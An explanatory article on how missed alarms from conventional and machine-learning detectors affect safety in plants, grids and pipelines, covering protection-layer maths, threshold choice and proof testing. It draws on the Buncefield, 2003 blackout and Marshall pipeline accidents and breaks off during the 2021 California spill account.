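# Missed alarms from machine-learning detectors in plants and utilities: safety risk, assurance and the choice of threshold

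## How plant alarms prevent accidents and what a learned detector changes

An industrial alarm alerts an operator to a problem that needs timely action. Refineries, chemical plants, pipelines, power grids and waterworks rely on alarms so that people can step in before a fault becomes an accident. Most alarms go off when one measurement, such as the level in a tank, crosses a fixed limit. Engineers now also use learned detectors, which are models fitted to data. A learned detector gives each new reading or record a score, and a score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. Either kind of alarm system can produce a missed alarm, or miss, when a hazardous condition exists but no alarm comes in time for the operator to act, or a false alarm, when no hazardous condition exists.

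A missed alarm seldom causes an accident by itself, because plants put several safeguards between a fault and its worst outcome. The harm from a miss therefore depends on what else has to fail. Engineers were estimating that harm long before plants used machine-learning detectors, and their methods still apply.

### One alarm, from sensor to valve

Alarm settings on a fuel tank are chosen to allow time for a response. In *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the UK's Process Safety Leadership Group (2009) worked out settings for a tank 20 metres high that fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. At that rate the level rises 4 centimetres a minute. The Group put the high-level alarm at 19.72 metres, which gives an operator five minutes to stop the flow before the level reaches 19.92 metres and triggers an automatic shutdown, which needs two minutes. An alarm at 19.95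 metres would still sound, but it would count as a miss because the level would reach the top of the tank in little more than a minute.

The chain begins with the level sensor, and if the gauge sticks, every later step fails. *When Good Alarms Go Bad* (2015), a review of overflow accidents by the safety consultancy exida, describes such a failure at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. A level instrument showed a falling level while a distillation tower was overfilling, and a separate high-level alarm never activated. The explosions killed 15 people and injured 180. The data link to the control room comes next. If it breaks, the screen may keep showing the last good value, and a frozen level looks the same as a steady one.

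The detector then evaluates the reading. A conventional alarm compares one number with a limit, and little can go wrong in that comparison. A learned detector adds a new way to miss an alarm, because it can give a dangerous state a low score. The threshold can also be wrong. If it is too high, the alarm comes late, and if it is too close to normal operation, the alarm chatters on and off until operators ignore it.

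An alarm that gets this far still has to reach a person. The horn or screen can fail, somebody may have suppressed the alarm and not restored it, or operators may miss it among other alarms. In the 1994 accident at Texaco's refinery near Milford Haven in Wales, operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes. According to exida, they did not respond to the high-level alarm on the drum that catches liquid on its way to the flare. The drum overfilled, a discharge line ruptured, and 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

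The Process Safety Leadership Group divides the operator's job into four tasks: observing the alarm, diagnosing the problem, planning a response and acting. The operator must complete all four before the process passes the point of no return. The Group asks analysts to consider the newest operator on the shift, and an experienced one who has never seen this alarm. It also advises caution about crediting an alarm at all if the operator may have to consult a supervisor before acting.

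The corrective action comes last. The operator may click to close a remote valve, or radio a colleague who has to walk to a manual one. The valve can stick, and the operator may not know it. At Milford Haven, for example, a discharge valve stayed shut while the control system showed it open.

### Protection layers and the tenfold limit

A protection layer is one of several safeguards, each meant to stop an accident if the others fail. Process engineers estimate their joint effect with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the process industry (IEC, 2003), shows the layers as rings around the plant. Ordinary control is the innermost ring, followed by alarms that operators act on and automatic shutdowns, then equipment that limits damage, then emergency response.

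The Process Safety Leadership Group accepts a safeguard as a layer of protection only if it is effective, auditable, and independent of both the other layers and the initiating event. In *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, Chambers (2016), an engineer who worked on the Group's guidance, summarised the test of whether a layer is complete as "detect – think – do". A separate level sensor with a bell fails that test unless someone knows what the bell means and has a valve to close.

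A demand is an occasion on which a protective function is needed, and the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the function does not work on that occasion. For a simple device that can break without anyone noticing, Chambers gives the average as

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} = \lambda \times \frac{T}{2}$$

where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous faults and T is the time between proof tests, the periodic trials that reveal such faults. The division by two reflects the fact that a fault can arise at any moment between tests and so lies hidden, on average, for half the interval. A switch that develops a hidden fault once in 50 years and gets a test every year has a PFD of 0.01.

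Engineers judge a safety function by its overall probability of failure on demand (PFD), which they calculate by adding up the PFDs of its parts. In an example with invented failure rates, the Process Safety Leadership Group calculated a PFD of 0.00377 for an automatic overfill shutdown. The sensor contributed 0.00303 of that, about 80%, and the valve almost nothing. Real proportions vary from site to site, but the example shows that the detecting part of a safety function can account for most of its PFD.

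Automatic shutdowns of this kind are carried out by a safety instrumented system, which uses sensors, logic and valves or switches to bring a plant to a safe state and is separate from normal control. The IEC grades its functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For functions that are rarely called on, each level is a band of PFD ten times stricter than the one before.

| Grade | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
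|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

An operator alarm usually doesn't reduce risk enough to meet even the lowest grade. When a plant counts an ordinary control system as a protection layer, IEC limits its risk reduction to less than a factor of ten unless the plant builds the system to the safety standard. Most alarms reach the operator through the control system, so the limit applies to them too. IEC has since replaced the 2003 text but kept the limit, which Kenexis, a safety consultancy, places in clause 9.3 of the newer version.

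British guidance applies the limit directly to alarms. The Process Safety Leadership Group allows a PFD no lower than 0.1 for any alarm function that does not conform to the standard, however reliable its parts are. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives its inspectors the same limit in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. An alarm function with a claimed PFD below 0.1 is treated as a safety instrumented system and must meet the full standard for one.

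The other reason for the limit is that an operator has to respond to the alarm. Human performance varies, so credit for it stays conservative, according to *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, an article on the engineering site Control.com. For any larger claim, the Process Safety Leadership Group wants a specialist to estimate the probability of human error in each of the four operator tasks. Whatever the estimate, the Group holds that no one can claim SIL 2 or higher for a function that includes an operator.

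An alarm can be credited with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, and many should be credited with less. The Group's conditions include a written response that operators practise, someone always present to carry it out, and a display on which a critical alarm stands out among many others. Time pressure raises the probability of failure above 0.1. If a layer is incomplete or shares parts with another, the Group's simplest advice is to claim no risk reduction for it. Similarly, if an operator starts the accident sequence by forgetting to stop the filling, the same operator's response to a later alarm may not count as a separate safeguard.

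### What a weaker alarm layer does to the accident rate

LOPA turns these probabilities into a yearly frequency. For each initiating event, such as a stuck gauge, the analysts multiply its frequency by the PFD of every layer, and by the probability of any further condition that the accident needs, such as a source of ignition. They then add up the results:

$$F = \sum_i f_i \times \prod_j \text{PFD}_{ij} \times \prod_k P_{ik}$$

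Here f is the frequency of initiating event i, the PFDs are those of the layers that protect against it, and the P terms are the probabilities of the further conditions.

Take a single hazard that places 0.1 demands a year on its protection, or one every ten years. Set the further conditions aside by giving them a probability of 1. The alarm layer fails 1 time in 10 and a shutdown system behind it fails 1 time in 100:

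$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 \text{ accidents a year}$$

If the alarm layer fails 1 time in 10, the accident frequency is 0.0001 a year, or one accident in 10,000 years. If it fails 3 times in 10, the frequency triples to 0.0003 a year, or one accident in about 3,300 years. With no alarm layer, there would be one accident in 1,000 years.

Regulators work with frequencies this low. In the risk matrix that the Process Safety Leadership Group recommends for a single scenario, the highest tolerable frequency band for fatal accidents is between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 years, and a site may operate in that band only if it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If each accident kills someone, the plant in the example is at the upper edge of that band, and tripling the frequency takes it outside.

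The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that half of the shutdown system's failures come from a level sensor that the alarm also uses. Each layer, tested alone, fails as often as before. But the shared sensor now disables both layers on 5 of every 1,000 demands, and the accident frequency rises to about 0.00055 a year, or once in 1,800 years. This is a larger increase than the one caused by tripling the alarm layer's failures. IEC therefore requires designers to assess common causes of failure across the layers, and between each layer and the control system.

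### What changes when the detector is learned

A fixed-limit alarm compares one measurement with one number. A learned detector scores a pattern across many sensors, so it can flag a dangerous combination of readings even when each is within its own limit. The Texas City tower shows why engineers want such detectors. More liquid was entering the tower than leaving it, but exida found that the control display gave operators too little information about the imbalance. A model that reads both flows might raise an alarm even when the level gauge is wrong.

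Sudarshan and Seider (2024), in *Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0*, compared eight learning algorithms as alarm systems for chemical reactors. Each model learned to predict the probability that the process would end up in an unsafe region, using temperature, concentrations and other process variables. To produce the training data, they simulated a reactor, defined its normal and unsafe regions, and divided the space between them with a series of boundaries along one variable, such as temperature. From each boundary they ran many short simulations with random noise and saved the state of each run that reached the next boundary. They then worked backwards from the unsafe region to calculate the probability of ending up there from each saved state.

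They generate data this way because real accidents provide so little of it. Linnosmaa, Tikka and colleagues (2020) observe in *Machine learning in safety critical industry domains* that a fault predictor needs labelled records of the failures it has to predict, preferably running all the way to the failure. Often few or no such records exist, because designers build safety systems to fail rarely. Linnosmaa and colleagues likewise suggest filling the gap with high-fidelity simulation. However, a real plant can have upsets that the simulation cannot produce. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

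Choices in handling the data also affect which events a model will miss. Sudarshan and Seider discard states whose calculated probability lies far from the average at their boundary, which makes the predictions more stable but also removes unusual cases. They split the remaining states at random into training and test sets. States that descend from the same simulated upset can then end up in both, which tends to make the test result look better than it should. Their error measure is an average over all states, so a model can do well on it and still be badly wrong about a small group of dangerous ones. To their credit, they also compare the number and efficiency of the alarms that each algorithm raises, a measure they found missing from earlier benchmarks.

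All of these errors can occur without a broken part. A learned detector can miss an event while its hardware works, the readings it receives are plausible and its scores look ordinary. Conventional devices can also fail silently; the Process Safety Leadership Group warns that high-level switches may sit idle for long periods with undetected faults. But a technician can find a dead switch by raising the liquid to it, whereas testing a learned detector reveals only its failures on the hazards that the testers thought to include.

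A detector with many inputs is also harder to credit as an independent layer of protection. Under the Process Safety Leadership Group's rules, an alarm cannot count as protection against the failure of a gauge if it depends on that same gauge. The more sensors a model reads, the more initiating events affect at least one of its inputs. The model may still work with one bad reading among forty, which is part of its appeal, but somebody has to demonstrate this for each failure in the analysis.

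### Measuring misses and false alarms

A yes-or-no detector has four possible outcomes. It can raise an alarm during a real event (a true positive), raise one when nothing is wrong (a false positive, or false alarm), raise none during a real event (a false negative, or miss) or raise none when nothing is wrong (a true negative). Recall is the share of real events that the detector flags. The miss rate is the share it fails to flag, or one minus recall. Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to real events.

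Suppose engineers test a learned overfill detector on 10,000 recorded tank transfers, 50 of which were heading for an overfill. The numbers are invented, and each row shows the same test at a different threshold.

| Threshold | Overfills flagged, of 50 | False alarms, of 9,950 | Recall | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 | 10 | 50% | 50% | 71% |
| Middle | 40 | 199 | 80% | 20% | 17% |
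| Low | 48 | 995 | 96% | 4% | 5% |

Lowering the threshold catches more overfills and raises more false alarms. Plotting recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and plotting precision against recall gives the precision-recall curve. Each threshold is a point on these curves, and a better model shifts the whole curve. The choice of threshold depends on how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.5% of these transfers.

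The miss rate feeds straight into the accident calculation. Let the sensor, display, operator and valve together fail 1 time in 10, as before, and put the learned detector at its middle threshold in front of them. The alarm layer now works only if the detector flags the event and everything else works too, so it fails with probability

$$1 - (0.8 \times 0.9) = 0.28$$

That is close to the 3 in 10 that tripled the accident rate. The low threshold reduces the figure to about 0.14, but only if operators respond as reliably as before despite five times as many false alarms.

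That is harder to believe in real operation, because the base rate, the share of transfers that are truly hazardous, is far lower than in the test. A site might have 1,000 transfers a year and one real demand every ten years. At the middle threshold, its operators would face about 20 false alarms a year and one true alarm every twelve or thirteen years. The same model's precision would drop from 17% to 0.4%. Recall would stay at 80% if the real overfills resemble those in the test, but operators would see about 250 false alarms for each true one.

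### Raising alarms, filtering them and shutting down

The effect of a miss also depends on how the plant uses the detector. If a learned detector raises its own alarms and the plant keeps its fixed-limit alarms and shutdown system, the detector adds a chance of earlier warning, and a miss leaves the plant with the protection it had before. If the plant removes a conventional alarm because the model seems to cover it, the miss rate becomes part of the layer's PFD, as in the calculation above. The same can happen with no change to the equipment if operators come to assume that all is well whenever the model raises no alarm.

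A model that ranks or hides alarms can fail in a different way, by putting a true alarm far down a list or off the screen after the sensor has worked and the conventional limit has tripped. A plant that already credits the alarm with a tenfold risk reduction can lose part of that credit, since the Process Safety Leadership Group requires a safety alarm to have high priority and to be detectable among many others. There is still a strong case for filtering, because nobody can work through an alarm every two and a half seconds. Hiding the right 270 of the 275 alarms at Milford Haven might have brought the flare-drum alarm to someone's attention. Assessing such a model requires the share of critical alarms it hides or ranks too low, because a large drop in total alarms doesn't show whether operators still see the critical ones.

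When a learned detector triggers a shutdown directly, no operator can catch a miss, so every miss makes the layer fail. The PFD of the whole function is therefore at least the detector's miss rate, and failures of sensors, logic and valves add to it. A 20% miss rate rules out even SIL 1, which requires fewer than 1 failure in 10 demands. If a detector with that miss rate replaced the 1-in-100 shutdown system in the earlier example, accidents would happen once every 500 years instead of once every 10,000.

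False alarms do more harm in this role too, because each one stops the plant. Sudarshan and Seider list lost production and restart work among the drawbacks of automatic shutdowns, and IEC requires designers to specify the highest rate of spurious trips they will allow. The middle threshold would cause 20 needless shutdowns a year, which few sites would accept. A higher threshold would reduce that number, but in the invented test above it would also raise the miss rate from 20% to 50%.

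## Alarms that never sounded: Buncefield in 2005 and the North American blackout of 2003

The failure probabilities used so far are based on the assumption that staff eventually discover when part of a plant's alarm system has stopped working. In two well-documented accidents, nobody discovered it in time. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a tank overflowed after its gauge stuck and its backup switch failed to operate. In Ohio in 2003, a utility's alarm software stalled and its operators did not realise for more than an hour. A learned detector depends on the same kinds of sensors, software and maintenance, although neither accident involved machine learning.

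### A stuck gauge and a disabled switch

The official account of the first accident is *Buncefield*, published in 2011 by the COMAH Competent Authority. HSE and the Environment Agency together form the Authority, which regulates major accident hazards. At 18:50 on Saturday 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow by pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. An automatic gauge measured the level and displayed it on a screen in the control room. At 03:05 the next morning the displayed level stopped rising, although the tank kept filling.

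The tank overflowed at 05:37, two and a half hours later. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and a cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and passers-by noticed it and warned the staff. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, which started a firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed no one. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) puts the damage at more than $1.6 billion. Five companies had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

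The gauge had three alarms, set at successively higher levels, but its frozen reading stayed below all three, so none sounded. The supervisors usually waited for an alarm before acting. They had one screen for all the tank gauges, and that night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four other windows.

The gauge had already stuck 14 times, about once a week, since the tank returned to service after maintenance on 31 August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called in the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. These repairs got the gauge working again, but nobody established why it stuck or entered the problem in the site's electronic defect log. The operations manager did not know how often it happened.

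A high-level switch, independent of the gauge, was set above the three alarm levels and should have sounded a final alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. If the tank's floating lid rose far enough, it would lift a hanging weight, which would raise a magnet and activate the switch. To test the circuit without filling the tank, technicians could raise a lever, which moved the magnet in the same way.

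The lever could also be lowered. This was useful for testing switches that guard against a low level, but it disabled a high-level switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not told its customers how much depended on it. Motherwell's staff thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and did not fit it. After the periodic tests, the lever stayed in the disabled position or was free to fall into it, so the switch could stop working minutes after passing a test. TAV has since added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal.

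### Three alarms on one sensor

A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several safeguards at once. Suppose a gauge is stuck during 1 tank filling in 20. Three alarms with separate gauges that stick independently would all be silent during 1 filling in 8,000, but if they shared one gauge, they would all be silent during 1 in 20. The extra alarm levels at Buncefield could help a supervisor who overlooked an earlier alarm, but they gave no protection against a stuck gauge.

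The switch had its own sensing mechanism, but it was not fully independent of the gauge. The same contractor maintained the gauge and installed the switch, and the same site management kept track of neither. The Competent Authority found that each device's unreliability increased the site's dependence on the other. Multiplying the two failure probabilities would have ignored this link and underestimated the risk of both devices failing.

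The Authority repeated the lesson from the Texas City explosion inquiry that overfill protection should be independent of the equipment used for normal monitoring and should not rely on an operator responding to an alarm. After the Buncefield explosion, the government's safety commission set up the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board. The Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* also called for high-integrity systems to keep fuel inside the tank.

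### Eighty-eight minutes without alarms

FirstEnergy's operators monitored and controlled their part of the Ohio grid through an energy management system, a set of computers that collects measurements and raises alarms. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) places the last valid alarm at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data accumulated until the program's input buffers overflowed.

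| Time | Alarm system | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm | |
| 14:27 | | Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects |
| 14:41 | Main server fails; backup takes over the stalled program | |
| 14:54 | Backup server fails | |
| 15:05 | | Harding–Chamberlin line trips |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server; alarms stay frozen | |
| 15:32 | | Hanna–Juniper line trips |
| 15:41 | | Star–South Canton line trips and stays out |
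| 15:42 | An operator tells IT staff about the alarm problem | |
| 16:05 | | Sammis–Star line trips and the cascade begins |

The backup server offered no protection because it took over the alarm program in its stalled state, which made this another common-cause failure. Each server failure automatically paged the IT staff, who did not tell the control room. When the IT staff restarted the main server, its diagnostics showed that every expected process was running, but nobody asked the operators whether alarms were coming in again.

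The rest of the system generally went on collecting valid data. An operator who knew that the alarms had failed could have searched the displays by hand, slowly and with some difficulty. But the operators took the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was working normally, and even used it to discount accurate reports. When the neighbouring utility AEP phoned about the line that had tripped at 14:27, the FirstEnergy operator dismissed the information as inaccurate or irrelevant. By 15:42 the grid was so precarious that the staff decided against a full restart, which would have temporarily disabled more of their computer functions.

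If the operators had known earlier, they might have changed the outcome. Task Force investigators simulated cutting off 500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41, and then another 500. They were unsure whether this would have saved the Star–South Canton line, which was already touching a tree, but concluded that it would have prevented the loss of Sammis–Star. The blackout reached an area with about 50 million people and cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion.

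*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry council responsible for grid reliability, traces the blackout to decisions and omissions by people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. For example, overgrown trees that FirstEnergy was responsible for trimming caused the three line failures between 15:05 and 15:41. The same reasoning applies to the alarms, since FirstEnergy ran a system that gave no warning when its alarm function stopped.

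### The software fault and the missing heartbeat

The supplier, GE Energy, took about eight weeks to find the fault, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). Engineers searched roughly a million lines of code and reproduced the crash only by adding delays while they fed alarms into the program. The cause was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes act in a certain order. Both had gained permission to write to the same data at the same time, and the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

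The window for this collision lasted only milliseconds. GE's Mike Unum said that the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering it, and doubted that more testing would have found it. Three million hours is about 340 years for one installation, but GE had more than 100 customers for the system. If 100 of them ran it continuously, a fault that appeared once in three million hours would affect one of them every three or four years. An order quoted in ADTmag's *Dont shoot the developer* (2004) required FirstEnergy to install all the fixes needed for reliable operation until it replaced the system. Those fixes could remove known faults but might not prevent a failure with a different cause.

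A heartbeat check can detect that a program has stalled, whatever the cause. The program sends a signal at regular intervals, and a separate timer, called a watchdog, raises an alarm if the signal stops. The Task Force pointed out that an alarm system can be set up to warn operators of its own failure, and that FirstEnergy's was not.

A heartbeat signal helps, however, only if it shows that the alarm program is processing events. A program in an endless loop is still running, which is why the restart diagnostics passed, and a heartbeat from another part of the software could also have continued. A more useful check would send a harmless test event into the alarm program every minute and confirm that the matching alarm appears in the control room. On 14 August this check would have failed within a minute or two of the stall, about 50 minutes before the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped. Operators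 would then have had a reason to search their displays and take the phone calls seriously.

NERC later proposed standards to make grid operators aware of whether their alarms were available. It cited the 2003 blackout in support, according to the federal energy regulator (FERC, 2020).

A heartbeat signal would have helped less at Buncefield, because the gauge could have kept sending the same reading every few seconds. Catching that fault takes a plausibility check, which compares the reading with other plant data. The Competent Authority noted that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the measured level did not fit the filling data, but the site had not upgraded.

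### What a proof test can and cannot find

Proof tests are meant to find the dangerous faults that a device's own diagnostics miss, and so restore the equipment to "as new" condition (Green, *Proof Testing*, 2016).

Suppose that hidden faults arise at a constant rate λ, and that a test every T years finds and removes all of them. At a time t after a test, the chance that the device has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when that number is small. Its average over the whole interval is the formula given earlier for the probability of failure on demand:

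$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t\,dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

The device in the earlier example, with 0.02 hidden failures a year and a yearly test, had a PFD of 0.01. If technicians tested it only every ten years, its PFD would be about 0.1, and it would reduce risk tenfold instead of a hundredfold. The PFD is an average over the test interval, and just before a ten-yearly test the chance that the device has already failed is about 18%.

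Few tests find everything. HSE works through an illustrative valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year. If technicians can test it fully only when the plant shuts down every four years, its PFD is 0.032. They can also move the valve part of the way every three months while the plant runs. This partial test finds faults that make up 0.009 of the yearly failure rate, such as a sticking valve, but not the remaining 0.007, which include a valve that fails to close completely. The PFD becomes

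$$\frac{0.009 \times 0.25}{2} + \frac{0.007 \times 4}{2} \approx 0.015$$

The partial tests run 16 times as often as the full ones but only halve the PFD. Almost all of the remaining PFD comes from faults that the partial tests cannot detect.

A test can also create a fault, as it did at Buncefield. If technicians leave the device disabled after a share p of tests, the average becomes roughly

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx p + \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

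If p is 1 in 20, the device with a PFD of 0.01 under yearly tests would instead have a PFD of about 0.06. More frequent tests would not reduce p, but a better lever would, as would having a second person check the lever's position after every test.

Alarms can easily go without routine proof tests. Wood, in *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, notes that standards require these tests for systems credited with more than a tenfold risk reduction, but that very little guidance covers systems credited with less, which include most alarms. Operations Engineer's *Testing of safety systems* reports that an association of engineering equipment users wants thorough testing of every system a site uses to reduce a safety risk.

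### Keeping track of what is switched off

Plants sometimes have to disable an alarm, for example to repair its sensor, and staff may forget to turn it back on. Kemble (2022), in *Final element failure alarms*, summarises the rules for alarms that protect human life in IEC 62682, the international standard on alarm management. Operators need authorisation to shelve (temporarily silence) such an alarm, and the site must keep a record. If the alarm is out of service for more than one shift, the site must provide a substitute alarm or procedure unless the hazard has gone.

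Buncefield fell far short of this. Staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the high-level switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank and did not get a new switch until 1 July. The neighbouring Tank 911 had operated without a working switch for at least nine months. All control room staff could also change the alarm settings, although investigators found no sign that this contributed to the accident.

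Something similar happened on the day of the blackout at MISO, which coordinated grid reliability across FirstEnergy's region. MISO used a state estimator, a program that calculates conditions across the grid from incomplete measurements. Shortly after noon an analyst turned off its automatic five-minute runs to fix a data problem. He fixed it, but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on and went to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but missing information about a transmission line kept the program from working properly for another hour. If the automatic runs had been set to resume after a fixed time, restarting them would not have depended on his memory.

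### Should a failed shutdown raise an alarm?

Engineers disagree about whether a plant should have alarms for the failure of its safety functions. For example, if a valve stays open when an automatic shutdown should have closed it, a position sensor on the valve can detect this and trigger an alarm in the control room. Kemble, a safety consultant at ABB, sets out both sides and leaves the choice to each site.

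Supporters point out that many valves already have such sensors, so adding the alarm may take only a small software change. It exposes a failure that might otherwise stay hidden, and operators may still have time to stop the process another way or order an evacuation. Engineers can also use the recorded failures in their reliability calculations. According to Kemble, plant owners report that inspectors are asking them why they do not have these alarms.

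The main objection to an alarm for a failed shutdown is that operators may have little time left to respond, because an automatic shutdown usually acts after their own attempts to control the hazard have failed. A shutdown also tends to set off a flood of other alarms, in which this one could be missed. Each new safety alarm needs testing and training. The position sensor may show that the valve's actuator has moved while liquid still leaks past the valve. Extra components can make the shutdown function less reliable, and operators may come to treat the absence of a failure alarm as proof that the shutdown worked.

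In an invented example, a shutdown fails 1 time in 100, and operators who receive a failure alarm can rescue the situation half the time. The alarm cuts the overall failure probability from 0.01 to 0.005. But if the added components raise the shutdown's own failure probability to 0.02, the overall probability returns to 0.01 and the alarm brings no net benefit.

The two accidents suggest that the case for a failure alarm should rest on when it sounds. The alarm that Kemble discusses sounds only after a shutdown has started and failed, so it would have stayed silent at Buncefield, where the switch never started a shutdown. A warning that the alarm software had stalled would have reached FirstEnergy's operators well before they needed the missing alarms. The case is therefore strongest where the alarm reveals a failed safeguard before the next demand. When the demand has already begun, a site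 needs to show that an operator can still do something useful.

### Applying these checks to a learned detector

A heartbeat check needs almost no change to work with a learned detector. Engineers can store a record that the model is known to score highly, send it through the live system every few minutes and check that an alarm reaches the control room. They also need to confirm that each sensor is sending fresh and plausible data, because a model will keep calculating scores from a frozen reading. These checks would find a stalled program or a broken data link, but they would not show whether the model could recognise a hazard unlike the stored record.

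A learned detector might have noticed the stuck gauge by comparing its reading with the flow into the tank, but the supervisors at Buncefield had no direct access to the flow rate in the pipeline filling Tank 912. The 14 earlier episodes of sticking could also have misled a model. None ended in an overflow, and most were never logged as faults, so engineers who trained a model on that autumn's data might have labelled them as normal operation.

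Two learned detectors trained on the same data may share a blind spot, so giving them separate sensors does not guarantee that they are independent.

Replaying a recorded or simulated fault through the live system resembles a proof test. It can show that the sensor data reach the model, that the score crosses the threshold and that the operator receives the alarm. But like the partial valve test in HSE's example, it tests only for some failures and leaves the others undetected, however often engineers repeat it.

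The proof-test formula also needs a change, because it assumes that a device works immediately after a successful test and may break later. A model that cannot recognise a certain kind of leak has that weakness from the start, so its miss rate takes the place of p in the formula above. If a detector misses 20% of real events and its hardware has 0.02 hidden failures a year, yearly tests give a PFD of about 0.21. Getting below 0.20 would require a better model or a lower threshold, because even daily tests could not do it.

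Periodic replays are still useful because the plant around a model changes. A technician may recalibrate a sensor, or the site may start to process a different material, and a fault that the model once flagged may then get a low score. A replay can reveal this if engineers add the old fault to current plant data, but replaying the original recording unchanged would give the original score. The tester must also make sure that the detector returns to live operation afterwards, the step that failed with the lever at Buncefield and the state estimator at MISO.

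Changes to the detector also need control. An engineer can raise a threshold or exclude a troublesome sensor in seconds, and either change may suppress a real alarm as effectively as a bypass. Retraining the model amounts to replacing the device. The Competent Authority found that when Buncefield's operator replaced the switch on Tank 912 in 2004, nobody formally assessed what the new design would change, including how technicians should test it. A retrained model may have a better average score and still miss a fault that the old one caught, so engineers should repeat the full set of replays before putting it into service.

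## Leak alarms that operators dismissed: pipeline spills in Michigan and California

Oil pipelines broke near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010 and off Huntington Beach, California, in 2021. Leak alarms sounded both times, but the control room staff decided they were false and restarted the pumps. The alarms came in time for someone to act, so neither spill involved a missed alarm. The operators failed at diagnosis, the second of their four tasks.

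### Seventeen hours at Marshall

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both spills. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) puts the rupture at Marshall, Michigan, at 17:58 on Sunday 25 July 2010, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Line 6B, a 30-inch crude oil pipeline, split open along about two metres of corroded and cracked pipe. Its owner, Enbridge, ran it from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. Three alarms appeared there almost at once, two for abnormal pressures and one because the Marshall pump station had shut itself down. Within five minutes the leak detection software raised the type of alarm that indicates the largest leaks.

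At 18:05 an analyst who interpreted the leak-detection software for the operators told them that the alarm was caused by column separation, a pocket of vapour that forms where the pressure in a pipeline is too low to keep the oil liquid. The alarm soon cleared, as these alarms do when the flow stops, and the operators stopped worrying about it. The line stayed idle for ten hours, as planned, while the pressure at Marshall read zero.

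The next shift started the pumps at 04:04, and the first new leak alarm came eight minutes later. A second analyst also blamed column separation, so the staff kept pumping to fill the supposed gap. Enbridge's procedures gave the operator ten minutes to do this before he had to shut down the line, but a shift lead used a draft procedure that allowed longer, and the pumps ran for about an hour. By the end, oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since the start. The operator told a colleague at Sarnia that the line had either drained during the shutdown or was leaking.

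Before the second attempt, the analyst told a shift lead that the alarms were false because the software was unreliable during column separation. But the software would also show column separation if a rupture had drained oil from the pipe and left a void, so the staff could not tell from its display whether the pipe had ruptured. They pumped again from 07:20 to 07:52, and more alarms followed.

At 10:16 a shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager doubted there was a rupture, partly because nobody had phoned to report one, and was content to let the control room try a third start. Residents had been calling the county's emergency number about the smell since 21:25 the previous evening, but the dispatchers did not contact Enbridge. At 11:17 a gas utility worker phoned the control room to report oil in a creek. Staff began closing the valves around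 the break within a minute or so, more than 17 hours after the rupture.

The pipeline lost an estimated 843,444 gallons, and the two restarts accounted for 81% of that. By the time the NTSB reported, the cleanup had cost more than $767 million.

The staff had good reasons to doubt the column separation theory. The land around Marshall is fairly flat, and column separation usually occurs where a line changes height. Enbridge also required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls when three of its listed leak triggers occurred together, and three had occurred within the first five minutes. The ten-minute limit dated from a 1991 spill of 1.7 million gallons in Minnesota, when Enbridge's controllers had blamed column separation and faulty instruments and kept pumping for more than an hour.

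### Eight alarms in San Pedro Bay

The California pipeline carried crude oil 17 miles from an offshore platform, Elly, to Long Beach. According to the NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024), two container ships dragged their anchors across it during a storm in January 2021. Nobody told the operating company, Beta Offshore, and over the following months the damage grew into a crack. On the afternoon of 1 October, a faulty separation tank sent up to 100 times the usual amount of water into the line. The crew had just repaired the tank when the first leak alarm sounded at 16:10.

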